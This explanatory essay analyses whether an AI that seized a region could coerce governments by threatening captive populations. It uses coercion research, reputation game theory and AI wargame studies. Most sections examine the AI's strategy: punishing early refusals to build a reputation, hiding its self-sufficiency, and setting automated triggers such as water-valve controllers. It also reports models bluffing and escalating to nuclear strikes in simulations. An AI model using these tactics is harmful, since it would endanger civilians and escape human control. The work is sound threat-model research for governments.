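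In May 2017 the WannaCry ransomware locked the files on about 230,000 computers and demanded $300 to $600 for each. A week later only about 300 victims had gambled on paying. Many doubted that paying would restore their files, and they were right, since the hackers made little effort to unlock them. But a locked computer is a small loss to someone with a backup, and Pauly notes that victims such as hospitals, which need their data immediately, are more likely to pay. Governments responsible for millions of captives would be under similar pressure to comply.

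A target that sees no way out may also attack. The United States supplied about 80% of Japan's oil until it imposed an embargo in 1941. Pauly, drawing on the political scientist Dale Copeland, writes that Japan offered significant concessions that August, and President Roosevelt replied with two more conditions. Late in November, when Japan was again ready for a deal, he added ten more demands. Japan's leaders concluded that the embargo would continue whatever they did, and went to war against a country they knew was far stronger. An AI that kept adding demands might similarly provoke the attack it was trying to prevent.

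### Refusing now to prevent the next demand

Sechser gives another reason why weak states defy strong ones. He argues in *Goliath's Curse* (2010) that giving in to a threat damages the target's reputation and invites more demands, so the weaker side resists even when a single concession would do it little harm. Pauly gives the example of Finland, which fought a hopeless war against the Soviet Union in 1939 partly to avoid looking like an appeaser.

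Those later demands raise C in the formula. The coercer can compensate by asking for less or offering something in return, and then even a target that cares about its reputation will give in. Sechser thinks strong challengers often fail to do this because they misjudge how much their targets care about reputation. An AI might judge this better than a superpower does, particularly if it could read the target government's internal messages.

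Pauly doubts that reputation is the main reason for resistance, because protecting a reputation for fighting makes little sense if it means certain loss today. He notes that Saddam and Qaddafi both conceded after learning how much their enemies already knew. Their enemies' knowledge made conceding less incriminating but did nothing to protect their reputations for resisting pressure. Both explanations can apply to a partial takeover. A government might refuse because it expects the AI to harm the captives anyway, or because it expects the AI to spare them and then make more demands.

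### How often states' threats have worked

Coercion by states often fails. *When Do Threats Work?*, the introduction to Pauly's book, puts the success rate of American threats at 18%, 29% or 31%, depending on how one counts. The political scientists Robert Art and Patrick Cronin reviewed 15 prominent cases of American coercive diplomacy and found no complete success, according to Cebul and colleagues.

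The most careful count is Sechser's. Sechser (2011), in *Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001*, collected 210 episodes in which one or more states explicitly demanded that another change something material and threatened military force if it didn't. The target complied in full in 87 of them, or 41.4%. Stronger challengers did worse:

| Challenger | Full compliance | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Higher military spending than the target | 59 of 163 | 36.2% |
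| Lower military spending than the target | 28 of 47 | 59.6% |
| Nuclear weapons, against a target without them | 6 of 33 | 18.2% |
| No such nuclear advantage | 81 of 177 | 45.8% |

This fits Sechser's theory, and Pauly's as well, since a strong coercer's promises are harder to trust. Cebul and colleagues also argue, with support from a survey experiment, that power strengthens threats and weakens assurances. But the comparison can easily mislead, because weak states probably threaten only when they expect to succeed. Strong states may often get their way without making a threat, which would leave mostly their hard cases in the data. A commentary for H-Diplo/ISSF, a forum on international security, cites the scholars Byman and Waxman for a reason specific to the United States, whose aversion to civilian casualties lets opponents hamper it by putting civilians in harm's way. An AI holding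 captives could exploit the same aversion in governments without having it itself.

Another of Sechser's results counts against the idea that making a threat more credible defeats its purpose by making the accompanying promise less credible. When the challenger mobilised troops or held conspicuous manoeuvres, it got full compliance in 81 of 162 episodes (50%), compared with only 6 of 48 (12.5%) without such a demonstration. The demonstrations may not explain all of this difference, since states may mobilise more readily over things they care about. Still, one wouldn't expect so large a difference if making a threat more credible usually damaged the promise by as much.

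These rates are a poor guide to how often an AI would succeed. The dataset leaves out threats by or against anything other than a state, threats between sides already at war, and threats meant to preserve the existing situation, even if the challenger has just created that situation by seizing territory. It would therefore exclude an AI that took a region by force and then warned governments to leave its data centres alone, even if the AI counted as a state. Scholars generally think that threats to prevent an action work more often than threats to force one, so Sechser's figures may understate how often such a warning would work. A demand to withdraw troops is closer to the cases he counted.

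### The dispute over nuclear blackmail

Nuclear weapons offer the nearest historical parallel to a threat against millions of people. *Standoffs*, a chapter from a 2017 book by Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann, uses the same data but a stricter definition of success: the target must meet every demand without the challenger using force. Nuclear-armed challengers succeeded 20% of the time and others 32%. The difference is no longer statistically significant after controlling for military strength, the stakes and other factors, so Sechser and Fuhrmann conclude that nuclear weapons don't help, not that they hurt.

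They give three reasons for this. Nuclear weapons are a poor means of seizing territory, because they may destroy it. Using them would bring sanctions, isolation and new enemies. And coercers seldom have enough at stake to accept those consequences. For example, Britain's nuclear weapons didn't persuade Argentina to leave the Falkland Islands in 1982, and Argentina had little reason to think Britain would use them.

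The political scientist Matthew Kroenig disagrees. In his theory, a state with a larger arsenal expects to lose less in a nuclear war, so it can run a greater risk of one and outlast its opponent in a crisis. Using another dataset, International Crisis Behavior, he found that states with a nuclear advantage were more likely to win. In a blog post, Kroenig (2013) called Sechser and Fuhrmann's results bizarre because some of their statistical models implied that military weakness helps a coercer. He also accused them of attacking a straw man. Everyone knows that nuclear threats are hard to believe, he wrote, and scholars since Schelling have studied how brinkmanship can get around this problem.

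Sechser and Fuhrmann have good objections to Kroenig's dataset. About 85% of its crises contain no coercive threat, and it counts the 1991 Gulf War as an American victory although Iraq rejected the ultimatum and the Americans had to fight. They also find little sign of brinkmanship. Nuclear challengers made a show of force in 78% of cases and non-nuclear challengers in 74%, which is not a significant difference. But their own data wouldn't include a threat that worked without being stated, although they tried to correct for this statistically.

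*The disadvantage of nuclear superiority* offers one way to reconcile the findings. It reports that superiority is associated with victory when the two arsenals are similar in size but gives no advantage when they are very unequal. A vastly weaker state usually gives in before a crisis starts, but it will take great risks if giving in would threaten its existence. In *Compelling with the Bomb*, Downes and Glaser (2024) take a middle position. They put the success rate of nuclear compellence at about 30%, with better chances for a state that can do much more damage than its opponent. The Stimson Center's *Why Strategic Superiority Still Doesn't Matter* (2026) rejects the case for superiority as incoherent in theory and often contradicted by the historical record.

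The reasons given for the failure of nuclear blackmail don't apply well to an AI with captives. The AI already holds the territory, and it can hurt people a little at a time without destroying anything it wants. It has few friends to lose and may already be under attack. Most importantly, it may be facing destruction. Sechser and Fuhrmann think nuclear threats can be credible in self-defence, when survival is at stake, and an AI that threatens to retaliate if governments shut it down is making that kind of threat. The nuclear record therefore gives governments little reason to assume the AI is bluffing.

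It does suggest that governments would have trouble threatening the AI in return. Sechser and Fuhrmann's list of failures includes American demands that North Korea release the crew of the USS *Pueblo* in 1968, that Cambodia release the *Mayaguez*, and that Iran free the embassy hostages in 1979. In each case a nuclear superpower was threatening a much weaker state that held Americans captive.

### How an AI differs from the states in these studies

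Some theorists expect a democracy's threats to be more believable because its leaders would suffer politically at home if they backed down. Sechser's figures don't support this, since democracies got full compliance 40.0% of the time and other states 42.1%. An AI's lack of a domestic audience may therefore matter little to its threats. It could even make its promises more believable, because domestic politics can undermine a state's promises. Congress obstructed sanctions relief for South Africa, and a change of president ended the deal with Iran. An AI has no elections, but it can change in ways that governments can't observe, such as through retraining, and nobody inside it would leak the news.

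An AI would also lack a long record like the one that let Iran and Libya judge the United States by how it had treated other countries. Libya spent months testing American intentions, while governments facing a new AI might have only days. They would have no earlier deals to study and no allies of the AI to consult or use as guarantors.

Pauly argues that promises between equals are easier to believe because each side can punish the other for cheating. Once Libya had disarmed, it could not punish the United States. Governments in a partial takeover might be in a stronger position than Pauly's targets because they can still bomb data centres, and the AI has some reason to keep its word while they can. A concession that gives up this ability therefore also makes the AI's promise less credible.

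The largest difference is what the target stands to lose. More than half of Sechser's episodes were about territory, and nearly half involved national policies. The threats were often deadly, but the challenger seldom held a large population hostage. If targets are more willing to gamble on a challenger's promise when the punishment is worse, as Pauly thinks, governments might comply on a promise that Saddam would have rejected.

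Iran did something like this in 2003, when the invasion of Iraq frightened it into scaling back its work on nuclear weapons, although nobody had tried to reassure it. But it gave up only part of the programme and moved some of the rest underground. A government that feared for the captives and distrusted the AI might likewise withdraw the forces the AI could see while preparing others in secret.

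## Whether a government that refused would be punished: single and repeated encounters

An AI that would lose by harming the captives has no reason to punish a refusal if it makes only one demand of one government. But several governments would probably survive a partial takeover, and each would see how the AI treated the others. The AI might then punish one refusal at a loss to itself so that the next government gives in.

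### When punishing one government pays

Suppose the AI loses 5 units of value by punishing a refusal and gains 4 from each concession. Suppose also that punishing a refusal, compared with letting it pass, raises each remaining government's chance of yielding by 0.2. With ten governments left, the expected gain from punishing is 10 × 0.2 × 4 = 8, which exceeds the loss of 5, so the AI punishes. With five left, the expected gain is only 4, so it doesn't. The AI breaks even at 6.25 governments, so it punishes only if at least seven remain.

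On these numbers, refusing is most dangerous for the first government the AI approaches and safest for the last. The AI can pick the order, and it would probably begin with a government whose people it can harm easily and publicly, because a punishment helps the AI only if others hear about it. If an AI harms captives and tries to hide it, governments can infer that it had a reason other than punishment, such as needing the region's electricity for its own computers.

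The 0.2 is the least certain of these numbers. Governments that watch an AI kill thousands of captives may conclude that it will kill the rest whatever they do, and so become less likely to yield. A more fundamental problem is that governments can work out when the AI will stop punishing.

### The chain-store paradox

An AI with six or fewer governments left doesn't punish, so each of the last seven governments can refuse safely. If a government refuses when exactly seven others are left, those seven already know that they can refuse safely, so punishing it won't change their answers. The AI would lose 5 and gain nothing, so it lets the refusal pass, contrary to the calculation above. The eighth government from last can therefore refuse safely too, and the same reasoning extends to the ninth from last and eventually to the first.

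The economist Reinhard Selten published an argument of this kind in 1978 as the chain-store paradox, and Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, restate it with simple payoffs. A chain store meets a series of possible competitors, one after another. Each competitor enters the chain's market or stays out, and the chain responds to an entry by giving way or by starting a price war that hurts both. The table adds the matching events in a partial takeover:

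| Outcome | Competitor gets | Chain gets | In a partial takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitor stays out | 0 | a | Government complies |
| Competitor enters, chain gives way | b | 0 | Government refuses, AI spares the captives |
| Competitor enters, chain fights | b − 1 | −1 | Government refuses, AI harms the captives |

Here a is larger than 1 and b lies between 0 and 1. In the last market, the chain has no later competitors to scare off, so it gives way, and the last competitor enters because it knows this. Fighting in the second-to-last market therefore can't deter the last competitor, so the chain gives way there too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier market, so the chain never fights, although most people would expect it to fight the first few competitors to scare off the rest.

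Selten's reasoning is valid, but it needs strong assumptions. Everyone has to know which round is the last and what the chain store gains and loses by fighting, and they have to know that the others know this too. Governments dealing with an AI might not know any of it.

### A small chance of an AI that always punishes

Kreps and Wilson drop the assumption that competitors know the chain's payoffs. In game theory, a type is one of the kinds of opponent a player may be facing, each with its own payoffs. Suppose governments think there is a small chance that the AI is a type that gains from punishing refusals and so always punishes them. An ordinary AI, which takes an immediate loss when it punishes, now has a reason to imitate that type, because punishing keeps the other governments in doubt. If it lets one refusal pass, everyone learns that it is ordinary, Selten's argument applies from then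 on, and every later government refuses.

The result is a threshold. With n governments still to answer, including the one deciding now, that government complies if it thinks the chance of facing the punishing type is greater than

**b to the power n**

If complying keeps the captives safe, b is C/H, the loss from the concession divided by the harm to the captives. With one round left, the government complies if the chance that the AI is the punishing type exceeds C/H, which is the earlier formula with r at zero. Each further round multiplies the threshold by b. If b is one half, the threshold for ten rounds is (1/2)¹⁰ = 1/1,024, just under 0.1%. With C = 20 and H = 100, b is 0.2 and the threshold for ten rounds is about one in ten million, and no intelligence service could rule out a punishing type with that much confidence.

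The threshold falls this fast because each punished refusal raises the other governments' estimate of the chance that the AI is the type that always punishes. When b is one half, a government refuses only if it thinks the chance of punishment is no more than one half. If the AI punishes it anyway, the others have seen something that was at most 50% likely overall but certain if the AI is that type. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, their estimate at least doubles. An estimate that starts at 1/1,024 can double only ten times before it reaches 1, so only a few governments will risk refusing.

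The threat weakens near the end. Suppose that b is one half and governments start with a 10% suspicion that the AI is the punishing type. They comply until three of them are left. The threshold is then 1/8, or 12.5%, so the next government refuses. In Kreps and Wilson's solution, an ordinary AI punishes this refusal with probability 1/3, so the total chance of punishment is 0.1 + 0.9 × 1/3 = 0.4. This is below 0.5, the chance at which refusing and complying would be equally good. If the AI punishes, the suspicion rises to 0.1/0.4 = 25%, and the second-to-last government is indifferent between refusing and complying. If it doesn't, the last two governments can refuse safely.

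In this model the AI gets nearly all its concessions without punishing anyone. A government therefore can't conclude that the AI is bluffing just because it has never carried out a threat, since there may have been no refusals to punish. The model is an important answer to the empty-threat argument because an AI that would lose by harming captives may still harm them, and p could be close to 1 for the first governments it threatens.

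In the model, though, one unpunished refusal proves that the AI is ordinary, and Kreps and Wilson admit that making reputation so easy to destroy strengthens their result. Real governments might instead think that the AI was waiting, or that an attack had damaged its drones. If letting one refusal go unpunished would do little harm to the AI's reputation, the AI has less reason to punish it.

An impatient AI also has less reason to punish a refusal. Kreps and Wilson calculate what happens if the chain store values later rounds less than the present one. If a concession is worth four times what an ordinary AI loses by punishing, the AI gives way at the first refusal when it values the next round at less than a fifth of this one. An AI that expects governments to destroy it next week, or expects to need no more concessions by then, might be that impatient.

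More seriously, the result depends on which unusual type governments have in mind. Kreps and Wilson suspect that a theorist could get almost any outcome by choosing the right small doubt about a player's type, and they say that game theory doesn't help with the choice. Their punishing type doesn't harm competitors who stay out. Suppose that governments instead suspect a type that kills captives whether or not a government complies. Punishing refusals would then make the AI look more like that type, so complying would look pointless. To avoid this, the AI would need a reputation for sparing captives when governments comply, as well as for punishing refusals.

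Governments might try to remove the doubt by finding out what the AI would lose by punishing them, perhaps from captured documents. Sharing this evidence publicly would work better than passing it around in secret, because each government may need to know that the others have seen it too. Kreps and Wilson credit the economist Paul Milgrom with the point that the effect can survive even if every competitor knows that the chain is ordinary, as long as each is unsure whether the others know. Similarly, a government that had seen the evidence in secret might still comply because it expects the AI to punish it as a warning to governments that may not have seen it.

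### Whether a takeover has a last round

The AI can make an unlimited number of demands even though the number of governments is limited. Kreps and Wilson find that their basic result is the same whether the chain store meets many competitors once each or one competitor many times. So an alliance that responds to the AI jointly is still in a repeated game if the AI can make another demand later.

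The last round would come when the AI no longer needed anything from governments, because it had its own power stations and chip factories, or when governments were about to destroy it. Nobody would know the date, although the AI might have a better idea than its opponents. If another demand always seems fairly likely, there is no agreed final round for Selten's argument to start from, and the AI has a reason to punish refusal even without an unusual type. It would therefore want to hide how close it was to self-sufficiency. A government with satellite pictures of a nearly finished chip factory would have some reason to think the AI no longer cared about its reputation.

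That might make refusing safer, but it could also make an attack more likely. Chupilkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, had AI models play a game in which two agents repeatedly choose to attack or do nothing, and the first attack ends the game. Attacking a peaceful opponent is the best outcome for an agent, and mutual peace is better than mutual attack. Each version of the game ran 80 times with four models and had a limit of ten periods. An attack ended 65% of games when the agents did not know the limit, and every game when they were told it. The agents' stated reasons included explicit backward induction.

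No agent in this game was trying to extract a concession, so the game doesn't directly test the chain-store paradox, in which a known ending removes the AI's reason to punish for the sake of its reputation. It does show that a known ending also removes any reputational reason for restraint. Which effect matters more depends on whether harming the captives would itself benefit the AI.

### Governments that refuse on principle

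So far only the AI has had a reputation to protect, but in Kreps and Wilson's second model both sides do. A single competitor repeatedly faces the chain store, which suspects that the competitor may be one that would rather enter and be fought than stay out. Such a competitor corresponds to a government for which conceding is worse than the harm to the captives, perhaps because conceding would greatly raise the chance of a complete takeover.

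An ordinary government can imitate one that never gives in, just as an ordinary AI can imitate one that always punishes refusal. The two then play a game of chicken. In each round, each side probably holds out but has a small chance of giving in. Each time the government refuses and the AI punishes it, the captives suffer and both sides look more stubborn. One side eventually gives in unless both really are stubborn.

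Which side is likely to give in first depends on the initial suspicions and on what each round costs. Let s be the suspicion that the AI always punishes and g the suspicion that the government never yields. In Kreps and Wilson's continuous version of the game, the two sides are evenly matched when

**g = s to the power c, where c = b / ((1 − b) × a)**

If a round of fighting costs each side as much as it would gain if the other gave way, c is 1, and the side that seems more stubborn has the advantage. But with C = 20 and H = 100, if the AI punishes a refusal, the government is 80 worse off than if it had complied, and if the AI doesn't, the government is only 20 better off. If the AI's gain from a concession equals its cost of punishing, c is 0.25. If the government then thinks there is a 1% chance that the AI always punishes, the AI must think there is a 32% chance that the government never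 yields for the two sides to be evenly matched. Large harm to captives puts governments at a serious disadvantage in this kind of contest.

The contest also requires both sides to expect further rounds. A government that expects only one demand has little reason to let its citizens suffer to build a reputation that will mostly help others. Kreps and Wilson find that when similar competitors each play once, an ordinary competitor that goes first nearly always stays out of the market. Allies who want the first government to refuse may have to compensate it.

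Some states have tried to gain a reputation for refusing demands by announcing that they never make concessions to hostage-takers. In March 1973, after gunmen seized diplomats in Khartoum, President Nixon said that the United States would not pay blackmail. The gunmen killed two Americans and a Belgian. Later governments found the policy hard to keep. In 1985 and 1986 the Reagan administration sold weapons to Iran to get American hostages in Lebanon released. Three hostages were freed, but kidnappers seized three more Americans in the autumn of 1986.

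Studies disagree about whether refusing kidnappers' demands deters kidnapping. *Why Concessions Should Not Be Made to Terrorist Kidnappers* (Brandt, George and Sandler, 2016) estimates that kidnappers' negotiating successes encouraged 64% to 87% more kidnappings, depending on the group of countries. *To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?* (Mellon, Bergen and Sterman, 2017) found no clear sign that refusing protects a country's citizens from kidnapping, and that hostages from countries that refuse are much less likely to come home.

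In a partial takeover, the AI already has its captives, so a policy of refusal can't deter their capture and can only make threats against them less useful to the AI. If every government has such a policy and the AI believes them all, punishing one refusal doesn't make any other government more likely to yield, and the 0.2 in the first calculation becomes zero. A government that adopts the policy alone is in a worse position, because the AI can expect no concessions from it but could still gain by punishing it to make the others more likely to yield.

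### Whether leaders learn from how others behaved

All of this assumes that governments judge an AI's threats by what it did before. Political scientists disagree about whether leaders judge other states this way. Jonathan Mercer, in *Reputation and International Politics* (1996), argues that leaders attribute behaviour they dislike to the other side's character and behaviour they welcome to its circumstances. An enemy that stands firm therefore seems resolute, but one that backs down seldom gets a reputation for weakness, because leaders assume that circumstances forced it to.

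Daryl Press argues in *Calculating Credibility* (2005) that leaders in a crisis judge the other side's threats by its power and by what it has at stake. One of his cases is the series of crises over Berlin that began in 1958. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev issued ultimatums and let the deadlines pass, yet American and British officials did not come to think of him as a bluffer. They took Soviet threats more seriously as Soviet military power grew.

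Alex Weisiger and Keren Yarhi-Milo reply in *Revisiting Reputation* (2015) that such studies look for reputation's effects too late. A state with a reputation for firmness faces fewer challenges. By the time a crisis starts, the challenger has already taken that reputation into account, so officials have less reason to discuss it. Using statistics on militarised disputes, Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo find that states that backed down in the past are more likely to face new challenges.

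Their finding supports the idea that an AI would lose something by leaving a refusal unpunished. Press's cases are closer to a partial takeover in one respect, since governments would be judging threats in a crisis that had already begun. If they judged as the officials he studied did, punishing one government might add much less than 0.2 to the others' chance of yielding. But leaders facing the Soviet Union could estimate its strength and guess which places mattered to it. Governments facing an AI that had existed for a few months and whose aims nobody knew would have less to go on apart from its behaviour, so a single punishment might count for more.

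### Three AI models in a nuclear crisis

The most detailed evidence on how AI systems handle threats over many rounds comes from a simulation in *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026). Three models, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, which made 21 games and 329 turns.

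In each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced what it intended to do, and then chose an action. The announcement, which Payne calls a signal, did not have to match the action. Both sides chose at the same time from 30 options that ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. They could see each other's signals and actions from the last five turns, and major deceptions stayed on record for longer. Each model could therefore build a reputation and judge its opponent's.

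Payne put the options on a scale that the models couldn't see, with all-out nuclear war at 1,000, and counted a signal as matching if the action was within 50 points of it:

| Model | Action matched signal | Did more than signalled | Did less than signalled | Opponents' ratings of "highly credible" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 71.7% | 17.8% | 10.5% | 51% |
| GPT-5.2 | 75.3% | 9.9% | 14.8% | 52% |
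| Gemini 3 Flash | 50.0% | 24.2% | 25.8% | 21% |

Gemini described its unpredictability as a deliberate tool, but opponents rated it much less credible than the others, and it won only 4 of its 12 games against other models. Claude's actions matched its signals 84% of the time at low levels of conflict, but at the middle levels, where nuclear moves began, it did more than it had announced 70% of the time. Payne reports that Claude's opponents failed to adjust, although they could see its record. A government that trusted an AI because the AI had kept its word on small matters could make the same mistake.

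Deadlines changed the results. Nine games had no deadline apart from a limit of 40 turns. The other twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, and if neither side had won outright by then, the side with more territory won. Excluding games that models played against themselves, GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games without a deadline and won six of eight with one, while Claude won all six of its games without a deadline and two of six with one. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one.

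In one game, GPT-5.2 had often threatened stronger action than it took. Near the deadline, Gemini predicted another bluff, but GPT-5.2 launched a nuclear campaign. Its earlier bluffs had made Gemini less prepared for the attack.

In Payne's deadline games, a nuclear strike on the last turn could win the territory that decided the game. An AI facing destruction might similarly gain from a final act of violence, for example if harming captives delayed an assault. Selten's argument might suggest that threats instead become empty as the end approaches, but in his last round fighting only costs the chain store money. Governments can't treat the last round as safe without checking whether the AI would gain from violence.

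Payne concludes that threats provoked escalation more often than compliance. He counted 285 threats of the form "if you do this, I will do that", and the opponent reduced its level of force on the next turn after 77 of them, or 27%. Threats therefore seldom worked, but this count alone doesn't show that most of them made things worse, because the other 73% includes opponents that carried on as before. After a model used tactical nuclear weapons, its opponent backed off in only 4 of 28 cases.

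Even the 27% overstates compliance, because models that backed off used less violence but gave nothing up. Eight of the 30 options were concessions, from symbolic gestures to surrender, and no model chose any of them in any game. A record of following through on threats didn't clearly help either. De-escalation followed 29% of Claude's threats and 27% of GPT-5.2's, although GPT-5.2 made many more threats that it didn't act on. But Claude's figure is based on only 34 threats, too few for a useful comparison.

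The rules probably explain part of this. In each turn, the side that acted more forcefully gained territory in proportion to the difference, so conceding meant losing territory. Some of the instructions also stated that backing down would encourage challenges elsewhere, and one scenario stated that whoever struck first would probably survive. Real governments would have more reason to give in, particularly with captives at stake.

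Payne also built in random accidents, which turned some nuclear moves into more extreme ones. Accidents caused two of the three all-out nuclear attacks, both after GPT-5.2 had chosen something less extreme. Gemini chose the third deliberately. A critique on the forum LessWrong, *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, objects that Payne's charts still count the accidents among the models' actions.

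Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm statistical conclusions and that newer models would soon replace the ones he tested, as they since have. The larger problem is that AI models played both sides. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, argue that games like this provide data about language models but little evidence of how human leaders would act. They also think the models learned from writing on nuclear strategy that covers threats and resolve much more than backing down. The simulation is therefore poor evidence on whether governments would yield. It is somewhat better evidence on how an AI might treat its own threats, though the models were playing human presidents with human advisers and voters in mind.

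### Later tests

The closest thing to a later test of Payne's results suggests that they depend on how the game is set up. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, put AI players in charge of two nuclear powers with a long-running border dispute. The players could make any move they liked, and at first they set their own aims. They avoided war, and did so again after League and Dawson gave one side new tactical nuclear weapons. The players used nuclear weapons only when League and Dawson told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms.

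League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and can't tell whether the missing goal or the free choice of moves explains the difference from Payne's results. If the goal explains it, their last version is the most relevant to a partial takeover, because an AI that seizes a region and issues demands already has a goal.

In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) collected about 380,000 answers from eight models to questions about nuclear policy. In the escalation scenarios, the models chose a nuclear threat or strike in 8% to 23% of answers, depending on the model. That share rose for three of the eight models when added sentences described a threat to the state's survival and mentioned a nuclear strike as an option.

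The models answered one question at a time, so they had no reputation to protect and no opponent to learn about. But Jensen and colleagues asked each question five times, and all five answers agreed on only 43% of the escalation questions. If an AI's response to a refusal varied this much, the remaining governments could infer less about how it would treat them from seeing it punish one refusal or let one pass.

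## Whether an AI could bind itself and prove it

An AI with no useful track record could try to convince governments by giving up its freedom to choose. In the earlier game tree, the government refuses because it knows the AI would do better to spare the captives after a refusal. If the AI could remove that option by making the harm follow automatically from a refusal, the same government would concede, and the AI's payoff would be 20 higher.

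A commitment device removes or penalises the option of going back on a threat or promise. In the usual example, two drivers in a game of chicken race towards each other, and one throws the steering wheel out of the window. This works only if the other driver sees it. Leskelä's *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios* classifies the devices that advanced AIs might use with each other and finds potentially serious drawbacks in all of them. It mostly sets aside whether an AI could bind itself to humans. Making a credible commitment to humans is probably harder, because a much more capable AI could more easily hide its intentions from them.

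### Automatic triggers and lost options

The simplest device is a machine that does harm when a sensor detects some condition. The AI might fit the captive region's main water valves with a controller that closes them if the signal from the data centres abroad stops for a day, whether or not closing them is still worthwhile. Leskelä thinks crude mechanisms like this suit destructive threats, because outsiders can understand them without understanding the AI.

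The Soviet Union built something similar during the Cold War, known as Dead Hand or Perimeter. According to Schwartz and Horowitz's *Out of the Loop* (2025), the system, once turned on, used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to look for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it found them and had lost contact with the leadership, it passed launch authority to a lower-level official in a protected bunker, so a person still had to make the final decision. Leskelä adds that the Soviets hardly mentioned the system to outsiders, which defeats much of the purpose of a commitment device.

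To find the water controller credible, a government would need to know that it exists, that it works, and that the AI can't turn it off. Engineers in the captive region might confirm that it exists, and a test on one town's supply could show that it works. It is much harder to establish that the AI can't turn it off, because the AI could have hidden a second set of valves or a software update that cancels the trigger. If the government thinks this is likely, the controller adds little to p, the government's estimate of the chance of harm if it refuses.

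A trigger can also go off by mistake. Leskelä notes that unusual weather has contributed to mistaken near-launches of nuclear weapons. If a storm cut the cable to the data centres, the controller might close the valves on people whose government had conceded everything. This raises r, the chance of harm after a concession. A simple trigger also handles compromises badly. If governments closed one data centre out of ten, the controller would have to either treat that as a refusal or ignore it.

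The AI could destroy its own means of preventing the harm instead of automating the harm. For example, it could wreck the region's power stations, so that the water pumps ran only on electricity from across the border. If governments then cut off that electricity to weaken the AI, the captives would go thirsty and the AI couldn't prevent it. Governments can photograph a ruined power station, but they can't easily rule out hidden generators. They could also bring in water by other means, and the AI would have made itself dependent on its enemies.

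Giving up options can support a promise too. The most convincing way to promise not to harm captives is to release them, and a government can check this by counting the people who cross the border. But the AI could no longer threaten those people, so it would be reluctant to release many of them while it still wanted something. Instead, it could destroy the explosives it had placed at the pumping stations. Inspectors could confirm that those explosives were gone, but not that the AI had no others.

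### Experiments on automated nuclear threats

Schwartz and Horowitz tested whether automation makes a nuclear threat more believable. In their scenario, set in 2030, Russia has invaded Estonia and Vladimir Putin warns NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces there. All respondents first read a vague warning, then an explicit threat to use at least one nuclear weapon if NATO used them. In the human-controlled version of the explicit threat, Putin would decide whether to launch. In the automated version, a computer would launch as soon as Russian sensors detected the attack. Members of the public read only one of these two versions, while members of parliament (MPs) read both.

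| Respondents | Perceived chance of nuclear use if NATO crosses the line, automated compared with human-controlled | Opposition to crossing the line, automated compared with human-controlled |
|---|---|---|
| 800 UK adults, September 2023 | 12.3 percentage points higher | Higher |
| About 1,060 UK adults, February 2024 | Higher | No significant difference |
| 117 UK MPs, October 2024 | 0.56 points higher, not significant | Higher by 0.18 on a 7-point scale |

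In the first study, 20% of those who read about the automated system strongly opposed crossing the line, compared with 10.9% of those who read about Putin making the decision. Its wording stressed that a computer, "rather than Putin", would make the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz dropped that wording from the later studies to test their theory harder, since a real system might include some way for a human to override it.

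The MPs put the chance of nuclear use at about 39% in both versions, but support for crossing the line was about 9 percentage points lower when the threat was automated. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have felt less sure of their estimates for an unfamiliar machine that nobody could reason with. The MPs may also have thought that backing down would be easier to justify to the public. Their answers are the most relevant to how governments would react, and they suggest that automation has only a small effect on p. But a sample of 117 could miss a moderate effect.

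The first study also asked how likely Russia was to use a nuclear weapon by mistake if NATO did not cross the line. Respondents thought this over 13 points more likely with the automated system. So r rose by about 13 points, while p rose by about 12. Because the gap between them did not grow, automation gave people no better reason to comply, yet they became more opposed to crossing the line. Perhaps they reacted to how dangerous the whole situation seemed, without considering how much of the danger a concession would remove. The MPs saw no significant difference in the risk of an accident.

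These results probably overstate what an AI could achieve with a trigger. Respondents read that British and American intelligence agencies had confirmed Putin's order and, in the automated version, that the launch system had been turned on. Schwartz and Horowitz wanted to compare both threats in a strong form, and they acknowledge that doubt about whether a system is on could make the automated threat less effective. A government facing an AI may have nobody who can confirm that the AI has set a trigger. Spies can recruit officers and intercept orders, but an AI might give its orders entirely inside its own computers.

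Suppose a working trigger would raise p from 0.4 to 0.9, and the government thinks the trigger has a 30% chance of working. Then p is only 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.55. The government might also ask why an AI with a working trigger hadn't let anyone inspect the trigger.

The experiments also replaced a human with a machine. Schwartz and Horowitz reason that a computer doesn't take into account whether a nuclear strike is irrational or ruinous unless someone programs it to. In a partial takeover, the threat already comes from a machine. People who expect machines to carry out threats without hesitation may expect the same of the AI, so a trigger would make its threat only slightly more credible to them. A trigger would matter more to a government that thinks the AI is calculating and would therefore spare the captives after a refusal.

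### Delegating the decision or changing oneself

The AI could also give control of the captives to another system with different goals. Leskelä draws on economic research about firms that appoint a manager to stay in a market regardless of profit. Such a manager will fight a price war that the owners would avoid, so competitors take the threat of a price war more seriously. An AI might put the waterworks under a smaller system trained only to punish refusals. To support a promise, it could choose a system trained only to keep the water running.

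The Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies conflict between powerful AIs, gives the similar example of subagents bound to instructions that others can audit. A government could send people to read the instructions or, preferably, to watch the whole training process, which Leskelä suggests would make a delegate more transparent. But a delegate able to defend the waterworks against commandos may be nearly as hard to understand as the AI itself, and the AI could probably outwit or overpower a simpler one. The AI would also have to prove that it couldn't dismiss its delegate.

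The AI could also change itself, either by training itself to dislike breaking promises or by rebuilding its decision-making in a form that others can follow. Leskelä suggests that early AI systems might be bad at making credible commitments even if they are superhuman in other ways, and that their successors might do better after redesigning themselves to be transparent.

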